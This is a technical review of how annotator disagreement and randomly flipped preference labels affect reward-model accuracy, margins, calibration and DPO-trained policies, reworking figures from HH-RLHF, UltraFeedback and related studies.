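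In other cases, careful annotators disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt asking for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects physical discipline, and the other lists methods. An annotator could choose either without misreading anything, and there is no correct label until someone decides whose values the model should follow.

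Such differences, including those of taste, are common. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39 percent of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. When they examined samples of these pairs by hand, they found that the length of the answers contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14 and 24 percent.

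### Why disagreement is not an error rate

Suppose that every pair has one correct label and that annotators make mistakes independently. Two annotators with error rates e₁ and e₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

agreement = ½ + ½(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

If two annotators each mislabel 15 percent of pairs and their errors are independent, they disagree on 25.5 percent. Their disagreement rate therefore overstates either person's error rate, and differences of taste or values inflate it further. Shared mistakes lower it. If both annotators trust a confident tone, they will agree on a wrong answer that sounds confident, and comparing their labels will not reveal the mistake.

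One widely repeated figure for error in preference data is actually a rate of disagreement between annotators. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) write in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 19 to 37 percent of crowd workers' preferences are noisy. Their source is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 people compare chatbot answers. Most were graduate students, whom the paper describes as more skilled than average crowd workers. They agreed with one another 81 percent of the time when ties were excluded and 63 percent when ties were included. Subtracting these figures from 100 gives the 19 to 37 percent range.

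The upper end is especially misleading because it counts as disagreement any case where one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. The vote counts (721 with ties, 479 without) imply that people picked opposite answers in only about 13 percent of all cases.

More recent agreement figures are similar. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports that two annotators pick the same answer 72.1 percent of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found 72.6 percent agreement among the labellers who produced its training data and 77.3 percent among a separate group. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on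 about 63 percent of roughly 320 test pairs.

The table's last column gives the error rate each figure would imply if both sides were equally error-prone and every disagreement came from an independent mistake.

| Whose labels are compared | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers | 63% | 25% |
| The same person three days apart | 68% | 20% |
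| Annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | 72% | 17% |
| OpenAI's training labellers | 73% | 16% |
| OpenAI's separate group | 77% | 13% |
| MT-Bench labellers, without ties | 81% | 11% |

None of these is a measured error rate. Agreement also depends on how precisely the task is defined. In *Play Favorites* (2025), in-house annotators trained on detailed guidelines matched a more expert team an average of 91 percent of the time on 210 items, though they were rating single answers rather than choosing between two.

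### The estimates for HH-RLHF

Estimates that 25 to 39 percent of HH-RLHF is mislabelled are based on models' disagreement with the labels. The lower figure is from Wang and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. On about 25 percent of the training pairs, the models' average score was higher for the answer marked as worse.

GPT-4 also labelled the validation set as a check. Among the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores most strongly contradicted the recorded label, its labels matched only 16 percent of the recorded ones, so many of those recorded labels are probably wrong. Where the average margin was near zero, 54 percent matched. The 25 percent therefore includes both wrong labels and close calls. It may also include correct labels that conflict with a bias all ten models learned from the data, such as favouring longer answers.

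The figure of 39 percent comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable labelling errors, flagged 125,334 of 321,600 examples. HH-RLHF has exactly half that many training pairs (160,800), so the program appears to have judged each answer separately. This is different from judging which of two answers is better. A mediocre answer that beat a worse one is labelled good, and a classifier that sees it alone may flag that label as an error even though the preference is correct.

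The same method flagged 48 percent of SHP, another dataset built from comparisons, but only 6 percent of UltraFeedback and 4 percent of HelpSteer, where each answer has its own ratings. Part of the 39 percent may therefore come from turning comparisons into labels for single answers.

Wu infers a much lower baseline error rate of 10 to 15 percent from the 63 percent agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. Two people who are each independently wrong 15 percent of the time would agree on 74.5 percent of pairs, so this estimate holds only if much of the 37 percent disagreement comes from something other than independent mistakes. Wu also says that injected flips add to the baseline, but randomly flipping 30 percent of labels when 15 percent are already wrong produces 36 percent error, not 45, because some flips correct wrong labels.

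The true share of mistakes in HH-RLHF is therefore uncertain. A baseline of 25 percent is reasonable for calculations, though some of that probably reflects close calls and differences of taste rather than mistakes.

### AI judges

AI models now supply many preference labels, and their published error rates have the same problem. Gao, Alon and Metzler's table of noise rates lists 15 to 34 percent for AI judges on MT-Bench. These figures match how often GPT-4 disagreed with human votes in Zheng and colleagues, which was 15 percent of the time with ties excluded and 34 percent with ties included. But the humans make mistakes too. If their error rate were the 11 percent in the table above, and GPT-4's mistakes were independent of theirs, 15 percent disagreement would mean that GPT-4's own error rate was about 6 percent. If GPT-4 shares the humans' biases, its error rate could be much higher.

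In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) test judges without using human labels. They show a judge each pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time, and count how often the two verdicts conflict. On hard sets, where one model wrote all the answers, even the best of the thirteen models they tested, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. Human judges were inconsistent in 33 percent. The test measures stability rather than accuracy, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would pass it.

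### How wrong test labels cap accuracy

Experimenters often flip only the training labels and test on held-out pairs from the same dataset, which still contain its original labeling errors. If these errors are independent of the model's own mistakes, they compress test scores in the way already described for flipped labels. With 25 percent of the test labels wrong, a perfect model scores 75 percent, and flips that lower true accuracy by ten points appear to lower it by five.

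The cap no longer holds if the model learns the annotators' shared mistakes, because the test then counts them as correct answers. Close calls also limit scores. If judges split 70 to 30 on a pair, no model can predict a single judge's choice more than 70 percent of the time.

A model can still be more reliable than the individual labels it learned from. Anthropic's largest reward model for HH-RLHF learned from crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This would happen if training averaged out some of the crowdworkers' independent mistakes.

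### Wu's choice-blindness experiment

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. Psychologists first showed it with photographs of faces, and Wu tested it on preference labelling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. On four trials per person, 200 in all, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected.

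Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment suggests that many choices between unfamiliar texts are weakly held or quickly forgotten, and that asking annotators to justify a label is a poor way to confirm it. However, 91 percent is not an error rate, because the swap came after the participant had chosen. Ordinary labelling records the original choice, which could still be sound.

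The figure also doesn't measure how many people would choose differently if asked again. In 69 of the 200 trials, participants did not report the swap but gave a justification that matched their original choice. The page also showed only one answer, so participants had to rely on memory. Repeating the comparison, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does, tests more directly whether choices are stable, though a choice may still change because the two answers seemed about equally good.

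### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Removing inconsistent annotators to reduce baseline noise can also change the aggregate labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. The data come from PluriHarms, in which annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, so the result does not directly concern preference pairs.

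The researchers measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within each type of harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency. They then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the rating exceeded 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

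The headline percentage seems to combine the two counts, since 17 and 11 make 28, or just under 19 percent of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If so, keeping only the consistent annotators would have changed about 11 percent of verdicts. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

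The more consistent annotators also gave higher harm ratings, so filtering out the less consistent ones changes whose standards the labels reflect. The discarded ratings aren't necessarily wrong, because prompts about the same type of harm can differ in severity, and a careful annotator's ratings should vary accordingly. Some inconsistency is harder to defend, such as when one person in another dataset rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency would produce better reward models.

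## Reward models trained on flipped labels

Several groups have trained reward models on real preference data after flipping a known share of the labels. In the best-known study, Shen and colleagues (2024) concluded that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of the labels are flipped. Later papers, including Wu's, cite this as evidence that reward models are robust to random flips. Experiments since then have had less reassuring results.

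### Four datasets at a flip rate of 30 percent

Shen and colleagues trained four reward models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on each of four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS (votes on chatbots' answers from a comparison website) and SafeRLHF (comparisons focused on safety). The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept when 30 percent of labels were flipped.

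| Dataset | OPT, 350 million | TinyLlama, 1 billion | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Thirteen of the sixteen models kept more than 90 percent of their peak accuracy. But guessing scores 50 percent, so these figures overstate how well the models held up. If a model's peak is 67 percent, roughly what Wu's smaller model reached on HH-RLHF with unflipped labels, it could guess every answer and still keep 75 percent of that peak. Llama2-7B kept 78.9 percent of its peak, which would be an accuracy of 53 percent if its peak were also 67 percent.

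A fairer measure is how much of the model's lead over chance survives:

lead kept = (accuracy with flips − 50) / (accuracy without flips − 50)

With a peak of 67 percent, Llama2-7B would have kept only about a sixth of its lead on HH-RLHF, and the 350-million-parameter model a little over half. Wrong test labels that are independent of the model's mistakes don't affect the share kept, because they shrink the original and remaining leads by the same factor. The share can also be compared with that of a learner that takes each single label as correct, which keeps 1 − 2ε of its lead at a flip rate of ε. That is 60 percent at a flip rate of 20 percent, 40 percent at 30 and 20 percent at 40.

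Shen and colleagues also tested the models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. Scores on ordinary chat and safety hardly changed until 40 percent of labels were flipped. On difficult chat and reasoning questions, most of the models did so poorly even without flipped labels that flipping them had no clear effect.

### Wu's dose-response experiment

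Wu flipped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models for one pass over the data. At each flip rate, Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters) three times. Wu tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs, whose labels were left unchanged. The table gives results for the smaller model.

| Flip rate | Fall in accuracy (points) | Lead over chance kept | Test pairs ordered differently from the clean model |
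|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 95% | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 86% | not given |
| 30% | 4.5 | 74% | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | none | 44% |

At a flip rate of 10 percent, the corrupted model ordered 11.3 percent of the test pairs differently from the clean one, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because most of the changes cancelled out. About 6.1 percent of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2 percent from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen between any two training runs, especially on close pairs.

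The reward margin fell much sooner than accuracy. To summarise its decline, Wu borrowed the half-effect dose from pharmacology, where it means the dose that produces half of a drug's full effect. Here it is the flip rate at which the average margin on the test pairs is half its clean value. Wu estimated it by fitting an S-shaped curve to each run:

margin(ε) = clean margin / (1 + e^(k(ε − ε₅₀)))

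In this formula, k sets the steepness and ε₅₀ is the half-effect dose, which was 16.3 percent for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger. These rates include only injected flips. If a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong, the total flip rates would be about 33 and 41 percent.

If a reward model reproduced the observed log-odds exactly, random flips would halve the margin of a weak preference at a flip rate of 25 percent, and that of a strong preference at a lower rate. For example, a clean margin of 2.7 would halve at about 16 percent. The smaller model's result fits this pattern, but the larger model's does not, because an exact fit would have lost at least half the margin by 25 percent. Wu suggests that models with more capacity are more robust. That may be true, but the two models also differ in architecture, pre-training and learning rate, so the comparison cannot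 isolate the effect of size.

The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10 percent of labels flipped and 0.29 with 30 percent. Wu also reports 0.39 at 50 percent, but this is a rank correlation, and the ordinary correlation was 0.15. When half the labels are flipped, they favour long and short answers equally on average, so any preference for length must come from chance, either in which labels were flipped or in the models' initial weights. The increase up to 30 percent is better evidence that models rely more on simple cues when labels are less informative.

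### Why the damage is hard to detect

A developer who trains one reward model on a dataset of unknown quality and gets 66.5 percent accuracy cannot tell from that figure that clean labels would have given 67.4 percent. The difference is also less than two standard errors on a test set of this size.

Wu shows that other tests are more sensitive. McNemar's test compares two models on the same pairs and counts only the pairs that one model orders correctly and the other doesn't. At a flip rate of 10 percent, Wu's averages imply about 520 pairs that only the clean model ordered correctly and 445 that only the corrupted model did. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 31, and the actual gap is 77. The test detected the corruption in 64 percent of comparisons at this flip rate, and in all of them at flip rates of 20 percent or more. A second test, which uses five trained models per flip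 rate, detected even the 10 percent flips reliably.

McNemar's test requires a model trained on clean labels, which a developer with a corrupted dataset doesn't have. The other test multiplies the amount of training required. The margin alone doesn't help much either, because a small average margin could also mean the answers in the dataset are close in quality.

### Best-of-N with a corrupted reward model

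Wu then tested whether the damage affects which answers the reward models select. The language model Gemma-3n-E4B generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Wu took the answer each reward model scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and used the uncorrupted reward model's score for that answer as the gold score.

With clean labels, best-of-N selection raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50 percent selection was practically no better than picking an answer at random. Since best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, the corrupted models must have ranked the answers differently.

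The reward models' scores for their own choices rose with N at every flip rate, including 50 percent. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A rising score from the reward model that selects the answers is therefore not evidence that the answers are improving.

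The gold scorer is the main weakness of this experiment. It was trained on the same dataset as the models it scores and agrees with only about two thirds of the test labels. Any bias it shares with a corrupted model, such as a mild preference for long answers, is counted as a real gain. The clean model is also in effect scored by itself, so its gain of 0.335 is probably close to the maximum. The result with 50 percent of labels flipped is more reliable, because labels with no information should produce no gain under any scorer.

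### More recent curves

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, give the clearest counterexample to the 30 percent rule. As a baseline for their method, they trained standard reward models with 3 billion parameters for two passes on three datasets, flipping 0, 20 or 40 percent of the training labels. One dataset was Skywork-Reward, which has 80,000 carefully selected pairs. The last two columns of the table show the share of the lead over chance that remained after flipping.

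| Training data and test | Accuracy without flips | Lead kept at 20% flips | Lead kept at 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, own test set | 68.1% | 91% | 55% |
| UltraFeedback, own test set | 72.6% | 76% | 56% |
| HH-RLHF, RewardBench | 66.5% | 95% | 87% |
| UltraFeedback, RewardBench | 71.8% | 93% | 76% |
| Skywork-Reward, RewardBench | 83.9% | 57% | 31% |
| Learner that trusts each single label | any | 60% | 20% |

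The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 83.9 to 69.4 percent at a flip rate of 20 percent, and to 60.6 percent at 40. This decline is close to that of a learner that treats every label as correct, and it shows no plateau. At 20 percent flips, the model was already slightly less accurate than the UltraFeedback model, which had started 12 points lower. Shen and colleagues had not found any such reversal between datasets.

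Flipping labels may have done the most harm with the best dataset because its labels were cleaner, and flips take more extra data to offset when the original labels are nearly always right. The HH-RLHF model's accuracy also had less room to fall, since it started at only 66.5 percent on RewardBench. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not distinguish between them.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rated how much better one answer was than another on a scale from −3 to 3, with 0 for a tie. The researchers replaced a share of these ratings with random ones and trained the model for five passes over the data, using a loss designed for graded labels.

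A random rating is on the correct side of zero three times in seven, on the wrong side three times in seven, and a tie once in seven. Replacing a quarter of the ratings with random ones therefore reverses about 11 percent of all ratings. Once ties are also counted, the replacement leaves as much signal as flipping 12.5 percent of the labels. The table uses this conversion, which ignores how strong each preference is. RM-Bench, a second benchmark, tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and avoid favoring responses for their attractive style.

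| Ratings replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

At 25 percent replacement, the model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but its RewardBench score fell by almost four points. The paper's main text nonetheless describes performance at that level as matching the baseline. At an equivalent flip rate of 37.5 percent, the model kept about 65 percent of its lead on RewardBench, far more than the Skywork model did at 40 percent.

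The same paper reports almost no damage when every rating moves up or down by one step. We can learn little about flips from this, because a one-step change can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it. The results do give an idea of how much scores vary for other reasons. The reasoning score on RewardBench was 80.4 percent with clean ratings, 72.6 with three quarters of them shifted and 88.1 with all of them shifted. More corruption is unlikely to have improved reasoning, so a difference of a few points between single runs is weak evidence of a real effect.

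*PaTaRM* (2025) tests a generative reward model, a language model that writes out which of two answers is better instead of giving each a score. Before training, the model was right on 81.4 percent of RewardBench. After 160 training steps it reached 86.5 percent with clean labels and 87.2 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped, so those flips did no lasting harm. With 50 percent flipped, the labels carried no information, and training on them erased ability the model already had, lowering its accuracy to 53 percent within 32 steps.

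The paper describes its training method as robust at a flip rate of 50 percent. A model cannot learn which answers are better from such labels, so any performance that remains must come from its earlier training or another source.

### Why accuracy, margin and calibration break at different rates

For Wu's smaller model, the margin halves at a flip rate of 16 percent, but accuracy's lead over chance is still 74 percent of its clean value at a flip rate of 30 percent. The measures differ because a pair counts as wrong only when the order of its two scores reverses. Suppose random error in the fit shifts each margin by about 0.3, and 30 percent of labels are flipped. A margin of 2 shrinks to about 0.63, and the model still orders the pair correctly 98 percent of the time. A margin of 0.2 shrinks to 0.08, and the chance of ordering the pair correctly falls from 75 to 61 percent. Label flips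 therefore shrink the margin on every pair but reduce accuracy first on the close ones.

The flip rate at which a model's lead over chance falls to half its clean value is harder to determine. For Wu's smaller model, which was not tested at 40 percent, it is somewhere between 30 and 50 percent. The HH-RLHF model in *Two Minds Better Than One* was tested at zero, 20 and 40 percent, and at 40 it kept just over half its clean lead. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses the same three rates. None of these experiments tested a rate between 40 and 50 percent, where the theory predicts the steepest fall for models with plenty of data.

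Flipping labels has a different effect on calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if answers to which it assigns a 70 percent chance of winning do win 70 percent of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the gap between predicted and actual win rates. Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback improved the model by this measure, lowering the error from 0.183 to 0.086.

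The model trained on clean labels was too confident. Suppose a model predicts the winner with 95 percent confidence but is right only 75 percent of the time, a 20-point error. Flipping 30 percent of the training labels would lower its confidence to 68 percent. If its accuracy doesn't change, the error falls to 7 points. At a flip rate of 50 percent, a model that gives every answer an even chance has no calibration error, but it is useless for choosing between answers. Calibration error therefore can't be used on its own to measure breakdown.

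How quickly confidence falls may still be informative. Predictions moved towards 50 percent faster in models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS than in models trained on the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more baseline noise, although comparisons between similar answers would also lower confidence.

### Testing the claim of robustness to 30 percent noise

The claim holds best for accuracy on HH-RLHF, where Wu's smaller model lost 4.5 points at a flip rate of 30 percent. It does not hold for the same model's margin, which had already halved at a much lower flip rate. The Skywork result shows that it does not hold for accuracy on every dataset either.

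Errors in the test labels make the measured drop in a reward model's accuracy smaller than the true drop. If a quarter of the HH-RLHF test labels were wrong independently of the model's mistakes, Wu's 4.5-point drop would correspond to a true drop of 9 points. The 50 people in Wu's choice-blindness study agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1 percent of pairs. The smaller reward model agreed with about 63 percent after training with 30 percent of its labels flipped, though on a different selection of pairs. Because the existing labels match new human judgements so poorly, they can't be used to measure precisely how much accuracy a reward model has lost.

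Larger models do not reliably withstand flipped labels better. Shen and colleagues found that Llama2-7B kept a smaller share of its peak accuracy than the 1-billion-parameter model on all four datasets. The measure may explain part of this, because a weak model that peaks at 60 percent accuracy can keep 83 percent of that by guessing. The chat version of Llama2-7B did much better on HH-RLHF, but its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset, so it did not have to learn everything from the flipped labels. In Wu's results, however, the larger model kept more of its margin. None of these scoring models has more than 8 billion parameters, while Wu puts typical production reward models at 7 to 70 billion or more, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

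The amount of data probably matters too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compares a standard reward model with a more robust design, both built on Gemma-2-2B. With 40,000 training pairs, the standard model trailed the robust one on RewardBench by 4 points without added noise and by 13.1 points with 25 percent label noise. With 400,000 pairs, the same noise widened the gap only from 2 to 3.1 points. This fits the rule that more labels can make up for random flips, although these gaps don't show how much the standard model's own score fell.

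The number of passes over the data matters because a model may learn the general pattern first and memorise individual wrong labels later. Wang and colleagues found that validation accuracy did not fall with longer training when the data contained only strong preferences and no wrong labels. In the *PaTaRM* test, flipping 20 percent of the labels lowered the generative model's score by about 2 points after 64 steps but did not lower it after 160, so stopping early would have made the flips look more harmful than they were.

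Memorisation did not appear within a few passes in the other experiments. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced every rating with a random one, even the fit to the training data barely improved over five passes, although the model had fewer than 9,000 examples to memorise. For policies trained with DPO, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a second pass raised win rates at every noise level, by about 12 points with clean labels and 8 points at the highest noise level. None of these experiments varies both the flip rate and the number of passes for a standard reward model, so they do not show after how many passes memorisation would outweigh the benefit of further training.

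## Policies trained on flipped labels

Developers build a reward model mainly to train a policy with it. Policy training could reduce the effect of the reward model's errors, because a policy can improve without an exact measure of how much better one answer is than another. It could also increase that effect, because training shifts probability towards the highest-scoring answers, including any that score highly by mistake.

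### When the right order is enough

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that training with a KL penalty gives the policy a higher average true reward than the reference policy whenever the learned reward ranks all answers in their true order. The sizes of the gaps between the learned rewards don't matter. The theorem assumes that the set of answers is finite, that the answers are not all equally good, and that the reference policy gives each of them some probability.

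The proof rests on a short identity. The trained policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a weight w, which is proportional to e^(r/β) and averages one under the reference policy. It follows that

gain in true reward = covariance of true reward and w, over answers drawn from the reference policy

If the learned order is right, w rises whenever the true reward does, so the covariance is positive.

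The policy's gain can still be small or slow if flipped labels have shrunk the gaps between reward scores. When Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback prompts, a reward model that had perfect accuracy but gave nearly equal scores did worse than less accurate ones.

The theorem's premise is very hard to meet. Sixty-four answers to one prompt form 2,016 pairs, and a reward model with 95 percent accuracy would put about 100 of them in the wrong order. The theorem gives no guarantee for such a model.

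A second theorem in the same paper seems to cover flipped labels. According to the theorem, with unlimited data on every pair, minimising any of a broad class of losses, including the logistic loss, yields a reward that ranks the two answers in each pair as most of its labels do. Randomly flipping labels at a rate below one half does not change the majority label on any pair. However, the proof relies on choosing the best margin for each pair separately, which is not always possible for a model that gives each answer a single score.

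Flipped labels can rank a worse answer above a better one even when the majority label on every pair is right. For example, answers W, X, Y and Z have true rewards of 0, 3, 6 and 7, and nearly all the comparisons are of X with W, Y with X, and Z with W. Clean labels would recover the four rewards. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the fitted margins are 0.76 for each of the first two comparisons and 0.85 for the third, so Y scores 1.52 and Z only 0.85. Flips compress one large margin more than two smaller ones, so an answer can rank lower merely because of which answers it was compared with.

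A policy can improve even when answers are ranked imperfectly, because the covariance may stay positive despite many mistakes. Whether it does depends on which answers the mistakes affect and how much weight they receive.

### What selection does with random errors

In a simple model of best-of-N, the true rewards follow a bell curve, and the learned score is the true reward times the remaining signal, 1 − 2ε, plus an independent, normally distributed error. The standard deviation of this error is half that of the true rewards at every flip rate. Best-of-N then achieves the same share of the gain from a perfect ranking for every N, and this share equals the correlation between the score and the true reward.

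| Flip rate | Pairwise accuracy | Share of the ideal best-of-N gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 89% |
| 20% | 78% | 77% |
| 30% | 71% | 62% |
| 40% | 62% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

When 40 percent of labels are flipped, accuracy exceeds chance by about a third as much as it does with clean labels, and the gain is about two fifths of its clean-label value. In this model, the gain from selection therefore falls by nearly the same proportion as accuracy's lead over chance.

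*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) optimised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against different reward models. More accurate reward models generally gave better policies, but results varied widely among reward models of similar accuracy. The link between accuracy and policy quality was stronger for best-of-N than for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that improves the policy through many small updates.

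### Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiment

In April 2024, Gao, Alon and Metzler ran the main early controlled study of how label noise affects policy quality. They used T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply helpfully in dialogues from HH-RLHF. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human preferences and treated its scores as the gold reward.

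The starting policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using the gold reward, with a chosen amount of error, so at zero noise no label contradicted the gold reward. They then trained the policy on the labelled pairs with DPO. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's answer had a higher gold reward than the starting policy's, so 50 percent meant no gain.

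The errors came from three sources, each tested separately:

- Random flips reversed every label with the same probability.
- Bradley-Terry sampling first divided the gap in gold reward by a constant, as in Im and Li's work.
- Gaussian noise added a random amount to each answer's gold reward and marked the answer with the higher total as better, as an imperfect reward model might.

The researchers adjusted each source until a sample of 1,000 examples had the error rate they wanted. They tested rates up to 50 percent in steps of five percentage points and repeated each experiment five to ten times.

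When the error rate was below 30 percent, raising it by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent, with win rates above one half on both tasks. At 50 percent, the trained policy did worse than the one it started from. Uninformative labels similarly erased existing ability in the *PaTaRM* test.

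Theory predicts this late, steep fall for a learner that pools many labels. Small tests at moderate flip rates can therefore be misleading, because a policy that loses only a few points as the flip rate rises from 10 to 20 percent could lose most of its gain between 40 and 50 percent.

At a given error rate, the source of the errors made no significant difference, even though Bradley-Terry errors fall mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label matters less. At high error rates, these errors spread beyond close pairs. To reach 40 percent on the summaries, the researchers had to divide the gold gaps by 3.9, which gives even a pair with a gap of 4 a 26 percent chance of a wrong label. At low error rates, none of the sources did much damage, so any difference between them would have been small.

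In all three sources, the better answer is also always more likely to win, so no kind of pair has a local flip rate above one half. Some kinds would if annotators consistently favoured long answers. The finding that only the rate matters applies to errors that leave the better answer more likely to win.

### Why a stronger KL penalty did not help

Raising β generally did not reduce the damage and sometimes lowered the win rate further. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did significant harm.

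The algebra of DPO suggests why. Liang and colleagues' formula for the preference probabilities that DPO learns from flipped labels does not contain β. A larger β reduces the changes in log-probability that produce those preferences, but it reduces useful and harmful changes alike because it applies equally to correct and flipped labels.

Removing low-confidence pairs worked better for some types of noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only pairs whose gap in gold reward implied a confident preference. A confidence threshold of 0.8 discarded more than half the data but consistently improved the win rate under Bradley-Terry and Gaussian noise. It didn't help with random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A threshold of 0.99 left so few pairs that performance suffered under every type of noise.

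This filter used the gold reward, which a developer does not have. It filtered pairs only by the size of the gap in gold reward, without checking whether the label agreed with that reward. Checking agreement could have removed every wrong label, so the result shows the value of knowing which pairs are clear-cut when that knowledge is perfect.

### A much flatter curve

In Nishimori and colleagues' experiments, raising the share of flipped labels from zero to 40 percent lowered DPO's win rate by only about five points, from 84.5 to 79.6 percent on HH-RLHF and from 60.3 to 55.5 percent on UltraFeedback. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass over 20,000 pairs and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its answers with reference answers. Chowdhury and colleagues, by contrast, report that high noise degrades DPO on both HH-RLHF and a task of writing film reviews with a given sentiment.

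Several differences between the two experiments should have made the flat curve the steeper one. Nishimori and colleagues added flips to datasets that already contained errors. If a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels were wrong to begin with, 40 percent injected flips would bring the total to 45 percent, where Gao, Alon and Metzler's policies were losing win rate fastest. The flat curve also came from a smaller dataset. Four pairs for each of the 93,000 Reddit training prompts would come to about 370,000 pairs, which at a flip rate of 40 percent are worth roughly 15,000 clean labels under the earlier rule, while Nishimori and colleagues' 20,000 pairs are worth 800. Their KL penalty was weaker too, with β at 0.1 instead of 0.5, so it did less to keep the policy close to the reference model.

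Random errors by the judge would flatten the curve, just as wrong test labels compress accuracy. But the 84.5 percent on HH-RLHF means that at most 15.5 percent of verdicts are such errors, and even at that rate a true fall of 20 points would still appear as a fall of about 14. It is harder to rule out a mismatch between the judge's criterion and the labels'. GPT-4o-mini was told to choose the more helpful answer, whereas many HH-RLHF labels concern harmlessness, so flipping them could do damage that this judge would not count.

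Similar drops in win rate can also reflect very different proportional losses in quality. If the difference in quality between the two answers follows a bell curve, a fall from 84.5 to 79.6 percent means that the average advantage shrank by about 19 percent, while a fall from 60.3 to 55.5 percent means that it shrank by nearly half.

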